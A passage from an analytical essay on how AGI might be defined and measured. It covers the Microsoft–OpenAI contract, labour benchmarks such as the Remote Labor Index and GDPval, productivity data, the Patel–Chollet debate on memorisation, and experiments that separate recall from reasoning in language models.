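The panel never had to rule. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but they amended the agreement again on 27 April. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*). Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported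 the same in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

OpenAI and Microsoft ended up with calendar dates in their contract without settling what AGI was. According to The Decoder, the immediate cause of the change was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared might breach the contract. Still, the companies had billions of dollars at stake and had already tried a board, a profit figure and a panel, which suggests that a workable definition of AGI is hard to write.

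The day before the amendment, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It included neither the Charter's economic definition of AGI nor any other.

### The Remote Labor Index

Researchers have had more success measuring how much paid work AI can do than the companies had agreeing on a threshold. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses real freelance jobs. The team, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After adding some work from other sources and discarding unsuitable projects, the team had 240 projects.

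Each project contains the written brief, any files the worker needed and the finished product a professional delivered. The work includes architectural drawings, product design, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. The median price was $200, though some cost more than $10,000. The team keeps 230 projects private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

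An AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs and create files as well as write text, receives the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished product. Three human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. A tie counts as a pass, so the standard is slightly lower than the Charter's "outperform".

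The team considered detailed marking schemes but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional, so it used overall judgements instead, which took an average of 11.4 minutes each. The judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because almost every deliverable failed. Two judges who each rejected 97 out of 100 deliverables at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. The team also checked every deliverable marked as a success, which is a better safeguard. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

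When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 1.7 per cent. Many of the failures were crude, such as eight-second videos where the client had asked for eight minutes, floor plans that did not match the sketches, and a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Judges found poor quality in 46 per cent of deliverables, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupted files in 18 per cent. The successes, such as sound effects for a retro video game, were mostly in audio, images, writing and data visualisation.

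The best score then rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3 per cent. Claude Fable 5 led at that point. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives its score as 15.8 per cent, while Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder give 16.1 per cent, a difference of less than one project in 240. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

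Better models account for only part of this growth. The Center for AI Safety says it paired the summer's models with a stronger harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it has and what it may keep. In the original study, GPT-5 scored 1.7 per cent when it worked by typing commands and 0.8 per cent when it operated a computer through the screen. The first score is about double the second, but the difference is only about two projects. A harness cannot plausibly account for most of a rise from six projects to nearly a hundred.

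Counting jobs and counting pay also give different results. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 per cent, because it tended to succeed at the cheaper jobs. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1 per cent of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth about 50 per cent more.

Mazeika and colleagues also deal with the question of cost, through a measure they call "autoflation". For each project they take the cheapest acceptable version, whether a person or a machine made it, and calculate how far the price of the whole set has fallen:

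autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest acceptable version of each project) / (total cost using only people)

Suppose three projects cost $100, $300 and $600 when people do them. An agent can do the first acceptably for $10 but fails at the others. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9 per cent, even though the automation rate is 33 per cent. If the agent needed $5,000 of computing power for the first project, autoflation would be zero.

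### What the index leaves out

The index covers only part of the work that the Charter describes. It includes 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories. It excludes physical work, work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring), work done in a team (such as project management), and work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking). Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could score 100 per cent and still do worse than people at the excluded work.

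The human standard is also unusual, because people automatically score 100 per cent: the professional's version is a finished job that satisfied the brief. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse. If that happened on, say, three projects in ten, an AI that scored 70 per cent would already be as good as a typical freelancer. It is therefore unclear how far 41.3 per cent is from ordinary human performance, though the gap is presumably smaller than the 58.7 points between that score and 100.

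### GDPval and the choice of tasks

OpenAI built its own test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from occupations instead of freelance listings. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and engineers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. These occupations are well paid or employ many people, and people do the work largely on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, a care plan or a set of slides. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

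An expert in the same occupation compares the model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which, and says which is better or whether they are equally good. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. A model as good as the professionals would score 50 per cent if the experts never called a tie, so 50 per cent is roughly the point of parity.

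The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI later reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Taken at face value, the last two results put OpenAI's models past the Charter's threshold for the 44 occupations. But GPT-5.5, a later model, scored only 6.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index.

The two tests sample different work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, at which models were already strong. The projects in their own test take longer, with a mean of 28.9 hours, and many end in a drawing, a video or a three-dimensional model that the agent has to inspect visually. Both results may therefore be fair, GDPval's for a trade such as law and the other for one such as animation.

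A third test gives results in between. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry, all of them long professional tasks with verifiable results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads, passing 45.9 per cent of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 per cent. The last two models score about half as much on the Remote Labor Index. Whether AI can do "most" work therefore depends heavily on who picked the tasks.

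These tests also share a limitation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a similar test called APEX-Agents for the research institute Epoch AI. They expect better scores to accompany real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even high scores would not show that AI can take over a whole profession. Besides turning a clear brief into a drawing, an architect has to find out what the client wants, notice when the budget will not cover it, and redo the plans when the council objects. In these tests, a person has done much of that work before the AI starts.

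### The scores and the productivity figures

If AI were doing a large share of paid work, productivity, measured as output per hour of human labour, should rise. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, found that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, when AI scores on tests of paid work had climbed steeply.

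The contrast is less striking once the dates match. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, after the quarter had ended, so its 41.3 per cent cannot have affected these figures. The right comparison is with Claude Fable 5, which scored about 16 per cent. If work of the kind in the index took up a tenth of all working hours, and employers gave AI every job it could do, they would save 1.6 per cent of hours, and output per hour would see a one-time rise of about the same percentage. If they handed over only a tenth of those jobs, the gain would be 0.16 per cent, too small to distinguish from the ordinary movement of the statistics. With Fable 5.2's score and full use, the gain would be about 4 per cent, which would be easy to see in the statistics.

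Employers have reasons not to hand over every job that AI can do. They do not know in advance which 16 projects in 100 will succeed, so somebody has to check all of them without a professional's finished version for comparison. Existing contracts, staff and routines also make it harder to hand work over. Slow adoption and benchmarks that overstate AI's abilities would both produce the same modest productivity figure, so national data cannot distinguish between them. Evidence from firms that had reorganised their work around AI would be more useful.

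Overall economic growth is even less useful as evidence, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside it does anyone's job. Axios (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, linked an upward revision of the growth rate partly to business investment in AI.

The economic definition of AGI concerns what systems can do, not what employers have them do, so weak productivity growth does not by itself refute a claim to have built AGI. This distinction also weakens one of the main attractions supporters can claim for the definition, that paid work is a practical standard anyone can observe. If systems may be capable of work years before employers use them for it, observers have to rely on benchmarks, and people often dispute which tasks those should include.

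### When the work changes

The value of work also changes when AI takes it over. Suppose that people spend half their money on one kind of work and half on another, and that AI learns to do the first kind at a hundredth of the cost. If prices fall to match and people go on buying the same amounts, the first kind will account for only about 1 per cent of their spending. AI would then do half of all economically valuable work measured at the old prices, but almost none at the new ones. If current prices are the measure, AI might never do "most" valuable work, because each task loses most of its value soon after a machine takes it over.

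Economists who measure inflation usually handle such problems by fixing a basket of goods and tracking its price. Mazeika and colleagues likewise use a fixed set of 240 projects. A fixed set gives a definite result, but it goes out of date, and a developer can train a system on that kind of work. The score would then show that AI can do the jobs of 2025, while a reader in 2035 might care more about whether it can do the jobs that have replaced them. If the definition changed with the economy, a system would have to learn new kinds of work to keep meeting it, so its speed of learning would matter.

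A collection of narrow systems raises the same difficulty. A company could sell a thousand programs, one for each major occupation, through a single website that passes each request to the right program. To a customer, this would be one system that can do almost any job. It would meet the Charter's plural wording, and a lawyer might successfully argue that it meets the singular wording of the 2019 contract too. The Remote Labor Index has a measure for each view. The automation rate is measured for a single agent, whereas autoflation uses the cheapest successful agent for each project and so treats all the agents as one pool of labour.

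The pool of programs is the better measure for someone who wants to know which jobs are at risk this year, because an employer can use a different program for each task. But when a new occupation emerges, engineers would have to add another program to the pool, whereas a single general worker could start learning the job.

### Whether full automation requires generality

Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that had automated enough work could learn new jobs. They give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living. Those people retrained for other jobs, which the calculator could not do because it lacked their general cognitive skills. An AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting", the researchers write, would probably have many of the same general skills as people, so it could take over new jobs as they arose. If they are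 right, the economic definition and the skill-acquisition definition would eventually apply to much the same machines.

Nilsson held that a machine with human-level intelligence could do most paid work. Others hold roughly the converse, that a machine that could do all remote work would probably have something like human generality. Either claim could be true without the other. Chollet rejects the second because he does not accept that automation amounts to intelligence.

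The argument holds only if remote work is too varied to cover with methods stored job by job. The index gives some evidence that it is. Its briefs are long and specific, the private ones cannot be looked up, and an agent that completes 41 per cent of them cannot be reciting answers. But the agent could still be relying on stored methods, and a company with billions of dollars can afford to train a model on many of them. Chollet's remark that developers can "buy" skill applies more strongly when more money is at stake.

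The argument depends heavily on the phrase "without overfitting". A system overfits when it fits its training cases so closely that it does badly on others. Suppose a developer commissioned 100,000 projects from the same 23 Upwork categories and trained a model on them. The model might do very well on the hidden projects, and a statistician would find no overfitting, because the hidden projects come from the same sources as the training ones. But that result would not show whether the model could handle a twenty-fourth category. If "without overfitting" means that it could, the argument's premise already contains most of its conclusion.

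Developers could separate these cases by keeping all architectural work, for example, out of a model's training, then testing how well it handles architectural projects and how much practice it needs to reach a professional standard. This would be difficult with models trained on much of the internet. Jobs that did not exist when the model was trained would be a more natural test, and more of them appear as the economy changes.

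The failures in the original study are some indirect evidence for the argument. Many agents failed because they could not check their own work and correct mistakes, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing through a game. People who learn to check their work in one trade usually keep the habit in another. If models rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent partly by getting better at checking, that skill would probably help them in new jobs too. But this is a guess, because the index does not measure how well skills transfer.

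Even if the argument of Mazeika and colleagues is sound, it applies to a machine that can do all remote work, whereas the definition in OpenAI's Charter also covers a machine that can do only most of it. Suppose that 80 per cent of remote work follows established methods and the remaining 20 per cent requires something that nobody has worked out yet. A system that had stored every established method would meet OpenAI's definition, at least for remote jobs, and still fail at the other 20 per cent.

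## The 2024 debate on whether memorisation could automate most jobs

In June 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether a system that only stored methods could do most paid work. Patel argued that larger language models would lead to AGI, though he said he was partly playing devil's advocate. The interview, published as *Francois Chollet*, marked the launch of a prize of more than $1 million for solving the ARC puzzles. Chollet was running the prize with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier.

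### Fetching a program or writing one

Chollet called an LLM a "big interpolative memory". To interpolate is to fill in values between known points, such as estimating the temperature at 2:30 from readings at 2:00 and 3:00. He argued that an LLM's memory holds small programs as well as facts. Given a problem, the model finds a stored program that fits, puts in the new values and runs it. Chollet called this program fetching. In program synthesis, the solver has no program that fits and has to build one on the spot from pieces of others. He was willing to call both reasoning, but he considered synthesis far harder and thought LLMs were very poor at it.

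Patel tested this with a question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics on which the best models scored about 95 per cent. In a class of 30, a fifth of the students are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Patel thought that a solver had to reason about fractions and combine several calculations. Chollet thought it only needed a template for such questions. In terms of the four ways to reach 5,050, fetching is filling in the stored formula, and synthesis is combining known methods, which does not require inventing anything from nothing.

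Chollet's evidence that LLMs retrieve memorised solutions came partly from the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of three, "cab" becomes "fde". Chollet said that LLMs could manage shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but would fail at nine. A solver that knew the general rule would find a shift of nine no harder than a shift of three. Researchers have since run more careful experiments with ciphers and arithmetic.

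Chollet's other evidence was ARC, a set of grid puzzles whose solutions can be written as very simple computer programs. Children can find the rules, but LLMs with vastly more knowledge could not. He attributed this to the puzzles being unfamiliar rather than to the grid format, because LLMs that had trained on some of the puzzles could solve small variations of them.

One entrant, Jack Cole, had reached about 35 per cent on the hidden puzzles with a small language model. Cole trained it on millions of generated puzzles, then trained it a little further on each test puzzle before it answered. Chollet said that without this last step, such a model would get 1 or 2 per cent. He saw Cole's result as support for his own view, because the gain came from letting the model adapt during the test, which ordinary LLMs did not do.

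Chollet used an argument from evolution to support his claim that no training can prepare a machine for a changing world. Many insects live well on behaviour fixed in their genes. Chollet argued that if the human environment had been equally predictable, people would also have evolved to rely on such behaviour. Instead, they evolved the ability to learn because their circumstances kept changing.

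### Drills, algebra and grokking

Patel doubted that people learn as efficiently as Chollet supposed. He argued that nobody expects a baby to know mathematics after seeing the axioms of set theory, and that children drill for years, much as a model works through its training data. He also objected that Chollet described an LLM that can solve any algebra problem as having memorised algebra, though nobody says this of a child with the same skill.

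Chollet conceded much of this. He said that a child who learns to add is memorising a program, and that most of what people learn in school is memorisation. He also said that humans are "never really doing pure memorization or pure reasoning". He insisted only that people can also handle situations that no memorised program fits.

Patel then brought up an experiment in which Google researchers gave the company's Gemini 1.5 model a dictionary and a grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and it could translate. This looked to Patel like rapid learning of something new. Chollet said he would assume the model had found a suitable template in its enormous training data. His main reason was that a model able to learn so quickly should also have solved ARC.

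Patel and Chollet also disagreed about whether larger models generalise better. Patel pointed out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could do school mathematics that GPT-2 could not, which suggested that larger models learn more general methods. Chollet accepted that larger models need less data to learn a new pattern, because they have more building blocks to reuse. But he maintained that GPT-4 had only gained skills and had "the same degree of generalization" as before.

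Patel cited grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, begins to get new ones right. His example was modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face (9 + 5 = 2), and the network eventually follows the general rule for it. Chollet replied that the network was compressing what it had stored, and that shorter programs generalise better. He called this "memorization plus regularization", where regularisation is any pressure that keeps a solution simple, and agreed that it leads to generalisation. He also agreed that LLMs have to do something similar, because they have a limited number of parameters and must express new programs in terms of old ones.

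Patel asked why this process should stop short of general intelligence. Chollet answered that a trained model, which he describes as a curve fitted to data, can only generalise locally. His whole case against LLMs depends on this claim, which he asserted without demonstrating. He also relied on a preference for short programs that he had questioned in 2019.

*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a long reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many members worry about risks from AI, judged that Chollet had won this part of the debate. It objected that Patel kept repeating that enough interpolation amounts to intelligence, which was the point in dispute. It said the two men talked past each other because Patel judged intelligence by what a system produces, while Chollet judged it by how the system produces it. It identified Chollet's most basic belief as his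 view that the world is complex and unpredictable, and suggested that he would have much more faith in scaling if he thought it less so.

### Chollet's concession

Patel finally posed a thought experiment. Suppose someone records the screen of every remote worker and trains a model on the recordings. The model then takes over all their jobs and produces trillions of dollars' worth of output. Patel asked whether that would still be memorisation.

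Chollet agreed that "with memorization you can automate almost anything as long as it's a static distribution", meaning that the system doesn't have to deal with change. When Patel asked whether most jobs were like that, he said "potentially", and that one could automate lots of things. He added that a machine could reach any level of skill at any task without intelligence, provided that somebody could describe the problem and its solution very precisely. In his view, this automation would be economically valuable but would not be intelligence, which a system needs once it faces "change, novelty, and uncertainty".

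Chollet accepted that a system might meet the economic definition of AGI by memorisation alone. Whether it could do so in practice depends on what jobs require. Ten minutes earlier, though, he had described software development as full of novelty and predicted that an employer would notice "probably on the first day" that a new programmer was an LLM. Patel asked several times which part of the job would reveal this. Chollet offered to send the programmer an ARC puzzle, and when Patel asked for something from the actual job, he said that programmers deal with novelty all the time. He described their work as building mental models of a problem, but did not name a task that an LLM would fail.

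### Whether jobs stand still

A distribution is static when the kinds of case that occur, and their proportions, stay the same, even if every case is different. An insurance clerk may never see the same claim twice in a career, though the general mix of claims hardly changes. When Patel asked about novelty at work, Chollet replied that Patel had never been in that room or interviewed him before. But a new room of a familiar kind is like the clerk's next claim, and on Chollet's own 2019 scale it calls for local generalisation, which he had always accepted that neural networks could do.

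Changes in a job are an obstacle to automating it through memorisation only if they come faster than the developer can respond. If the tax rules change every April and the developer trains a new model by May, the system is out of date for a few weeks a year, even though the model never learned anything on the job. In Chollet's terms, the intelligence would lie with the developer, but the customer would still get a correct tax return.

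Software development has changed since the interview. Meyersohn (2026) reported for CNN in April, in *The demise of software engineering jobs has been greatly exaggerated*, that developers were spending less time on routine coding and more on designing software and supervising AI agents. A model trained on recordings of programmers' screens from June 2024 would have learned a job in which people wrote much more of the routine code by hand. That supports Chollet's view of the work. But LLMs caused the change, and LLM developers kept retraining them as it went on, so it also shows how far retraining can keep up.

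Jobs can also be hard to automate through memorisation because they differ from one workplace to the next. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher called this a textbook problem and said one could easily train a model to do it. Patel agreed, but thought it would never be worth the trouble, because the model would have to learn how that laboratory prepares its slides, and then somebody would have to start again on the laboratory's next small task. Even if such tasks never change over time, the work of covering thousands of them separately still prevents automation.

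Nobody yet knows how much paid work is like this. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

### Whether "memorisation" can be tested

Patel complained during the interview that when models deal with novelty, "then you just call it interpolation". If Chollet can describe every success as retrieval, no result could count against his view. His answer about Gemini 1.5 comes close to doing this, because he only assumed that the right template was in the training data, which nobody outside Google could check.

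The cipher is a better case for him because it could show the claim to be false. A model that has stored particular shifts should do badly at unusual ones, which a model that has learned the general rule should handle. A claim of memorisation is testable only if someone says in advance which changes to a problem will defeat the model.

Chollet was also fairly clear about what would count as a legitimate success on ARC. Two of Patel's friends said they had reached 25 per cent on the public puzzles, partly by having the model Claude 3 Opus write a program for each one. Chollet did not object to letting a model write and run programs. He warned that "with enough scale, you can always cheat", and he would count it as cheating to generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them in the hope that some would overlap with the hidden test.

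By this standard, the same correct answer can count as fetching in one model and synthesis in another, depending on what each trained on. Outsiders can't tell which it is without knowing the training data, and Knoop complained in the same interview that OpenAI and Google no longer published such technical details. The standard also doesn't specify how closely a training puzzle must resemble the test puzzle for the solution to count as fetching. Chollet described pattern matching and reasoning as two ends of a spectrum.

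The reply on the Effective Altruism Forum defends the sceptics with an idea from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who held that researchers may protect the core of a theory by giving up secondary assumptions. Sceptics can keep their belief that scaling will not lead to AGI and drop the assumption that ordinary benchmarks measure progress towards it. But Lakatos respected a theory only if it went on to predict new facts. Chollet's forecasts are therefore better evidence for his theory than his descriptions of what models had already done.

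### What Chollet predicted

Chollet said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. He did not say how many cases that would take. He also said an LLM that solved 80 per cent of ARC would "quite possibly" put the field on track for AGI, as long as its developers had not tried to anticipate the test in its training.

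He was "pretty skeptical" that any LLM would reach 80 per cent within a year, though he did not rule it out. OpenAI's o3 passed that mark in December 2024, six months after the interview, when OpenAI ran it with a very large amount of computing power.

Optimists and Chollet also disagreed about how hard it would be to add deliberate reasoning to LLMs. Patel reported that his more optimistic friends expected to do this within a couple of years by rewarding the chains of thought that ended in correct answers, which they considered relatively straightforward. Chollet called it "the very hard and unobvious part" and expected the solution to be mostly a systematic search through possible programs, with neural networks suggesting where to look. A year later, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025) that o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were "actually reasoning", breaking problems down and correcting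 themselves. Developers had trained the new reasoning models largely as the optimists had described. The optimists' forecast on this point was better than Chollet's, although he was right to insist that models needed to do more work at the time of the test.

### Software engineers since 2024

Chollet also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years' time, by June 2029. Half of that period has passed, and the forecast is holding so far in the United States. The number of software developers there has grown by more than 400,000 since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to *Why hasn’t AI killed the software developer jobs?* (2026) by TPRI, a research group at Boston University. Slashdot quotes James Bessen, the group's director, as putting the total at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, 19 per cent above the 2022 figure.

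Some of that growth may have come before the interview, and another official count is almost flat. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection to 2033 started from about 1.7 million developers, as ChannelNews reported in *Augmentation de 18% de l'emploi des développeurs attendue d’ici à 2033*. Its latest projection starts from about 1.72 million in 2025, according to UA.News' *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI*. The two official counts differ too much to compare with each other, so only changes within each are meaningful. The bureau still expects growth, but its forecast has fallen from 18 per cent by 2033 to 15 per cent by 2034 and now 10 per cent by 2035.

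The totals also do not show differences by age and seniority. IBTimes Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) cites Stanford research showing that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20 per cent since 2024. Job advertisements for developers have risen almost 15 per cent since February 2025, while advertisements in general fell. However, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, found that senior roles made up 71 per cent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. The index of developer advertisements stood at 78.1 in October 2026, up from a low of 61.1 in May 2025 but far below its 2022 peak of 233.8.

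The bureau separately counts "computer programmers", who mainly write code to other people's specifications. Of all software workers, they have the jobs closest to the kind Chollet thought memorisation could automate. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a series from the US central bank's data service, shows 422,000 of them in full-time work in 2022, 325,000 in 2024 and 352,000 in 2025. The fall fits his account, but most of it had happened by the year of the interview, when AI could do much less than now. The number has since partly recovered.

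Even if Chollet's forecast comes true, it will not confirm his reason for making it. He told Patel that if LLMs could develop software for problems they had never seen, nobody would need software engineers. By that reasoning, the continued employment of engineers is evidence that LLMs only retrieve what they have memorised. He also said that engineers used LLMs to copy snippets of code for common actions. Expansión's *Hay más empleos para programadores, pero la IA complica el camino* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI agents contributed to a third of the code changes that developers proposed on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. Employment had not fallen as a result.

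Bessen's explanation is based on demand rather than novelty. When machines made cotton cloth cheap in the nineteenth century, people bought a hundred times as much of it, and the industry hired more workers. The same may be happening with software. TPRI (2026) calculates that output per developer grew by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 3.9 per cent over the previous two decades, though it calls the recent figures only suggestive. If customers want enough extra software, the number of engineers can rise whether the models retrieve memorised programs or write new ones, so headcount is not evidence for either.

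### Patel's turn to learning on the job

Within a year of the interview, Patel was arguing against a claim close to his own thought experiment. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if AI stopped improving, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel replied in his June 2025 essay that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated their work five out of ten, but was more troubled that it never improved.

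Patel called the missing ability continual learning. He argued that human employees are useful mainly because they build up knowledge of their workplace, examine their own failures and get a little better each week. An LLM can pick up a user's preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends. Written instructions are a poor substitute, which Patel compared to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

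By December 2025 Patel had come close to Chollet's position on jobs. He wrote that nobody could automate even a single job by giving a model a fixed set of skills, because each day's work calls for judgement and knowledge of the particular workplace. AI companies were nevertheless paying for such training, with practice environments for using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel thought this contradicted the expectation that AGI would arrive soon, because the training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and AGI was not close if they were not.

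Unlike Chollet, Patel defined AGI economically, as something like the ability to automate 95 per cent of knowledge work completely, and he treated learning as the means of getting there. The learning he had in mind also differs somewhat from what ARC measures. An ARC puzzle takes minutes, while Patel wanted a video editor who would understand his channel and his audience after six months. A system that forgot everything overnight could excel at the puzzles and still be useless as an editor.

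Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that the gap between people and models was a matter of degree. People learn at work largely by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and developers could train a model similarly, on feedback and its own judgement of its results. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but they were improving at both. Greenblatt also suspected that simple extra training would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that something other than learning was holding AI back in most work.

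Researchers at Anthropic were even more confident. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems. It also reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that AI could automate software engineering even if it did not generalise beyond tasks with checkable results, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

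Patel gave the best argument against his own position in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay of June 2026. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a developer might fit those six months into the context window, the material a model can consult while it works, without ever changing the model's parameters. He was not convinced, because models need enormous amounts of practice to acquire a skill, and there is no way to get that much practice at many skills. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task at once, each with its own copy of the files, but Amazon would block them if they all practised on the same checkout page. Nobody can rerun an election campaign or a court case a thousand times to find out which decision made the difference.

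In November 2026, Patel still held that AI's weak learning limited what it could do at work, even though he now expected superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor".

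## Experiments that separate recall from reasoning

A solver that relies on stored answers or templates should fail when a problem changes in a way they don't cover. Since 2023 researchers have used this idea to test language models. They take a task that a model does well, change the numbers, the wording or a convention while keeping the logic, and measure how far the score falls. If it hardly falls, the model probably has a general method. A large fall suggests that the model depended on the familiar version, as long as the new version is no harder. Many of the disputes about these experiments are over whether the new version is harder.

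### Adding in base nine

Addition in an unusual base is a simple example. Base nine has the digits 0 to 8, and the left-hand column of a two-digit number counts nines instead of tens. To add 45 and 38, a pupil starts on the right, where 5 and 8 make thirteen, or one nine and four. The pupil writes 4, carries 1, and gets 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 in the next column, so the answer is 84. This is the procedure taught in schools, except that the carry comes at nine instead of ten. A pupil who recites the base-ten answer will write 83.

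Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 1,000 two-digit sums and told it to work step by step. It got 98.2 per cent right in base ten and 38.6 per cent in base nine. It had mostly understood the instructions, since it could give the next number in base nine (20 comes after 18) 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 also scored higher in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. Difficulty alone does not explain this, since base 16 needs six extra digits and base 11 needs only one.

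The researchers found similar falls in performance across 11 kinds of task. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a four-move chess opening was legal 87.8 per cent of the time. When they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 53.6 per cent, barely better than chance, although it could correctly say where the pieces now stood. Its accuracy at predicting what a short computer program would do fell from 73.5 to 24.8 per cent when lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0.

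However, GPT-4's base-nine accuracy rose to 88.4 per cent after 16 worked examples, with no change to its parameters, so it was not simply reciting. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They accepted that some of their variants might be harder than the originals, and that people might also do worse on them when short of time. They thought people would cope if they had long enough, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

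### Common and rare ciphers

Chollet's claim that models could decode only the popular versions of the Caesar cipher followed the same reasoning. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had already tested the idea. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 letters were the most common in a large collection of web text. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle answers and spoilers. GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 decoded a shift of 13 significantly better than a shift of 2, although a shift of 2 is easier to decode by counting along the alphabet.

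Frequency did not fully predict accuracy, as GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, the most common shift. One possible reason is that 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain how ciphers work. GPT-4 also decoded 51 per cent of messages when the hidden text was a likely string of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. The cipher's rule is the same for any text, so a solver that followed it exactly would show no such difference.

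Shift ciphers help separate recall from reasoning because their difficulty and familiarity vary differently with the size of the shift. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that each extra letter of shift adds a step, while familiarity peaks at a few particular shifts. The study had models write out their steps and found signs of both recall and reasoning. Longer shifts generally led to more mistakes, as though every step carried a small risk of error, but accuracy jumped again at 13, one of the familiar shifts.

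McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the earlier tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* The model was much better than older ones at rare versions of common tasks, but it still did better when the right answer was a likely piece of text.

### School sums with new numbers

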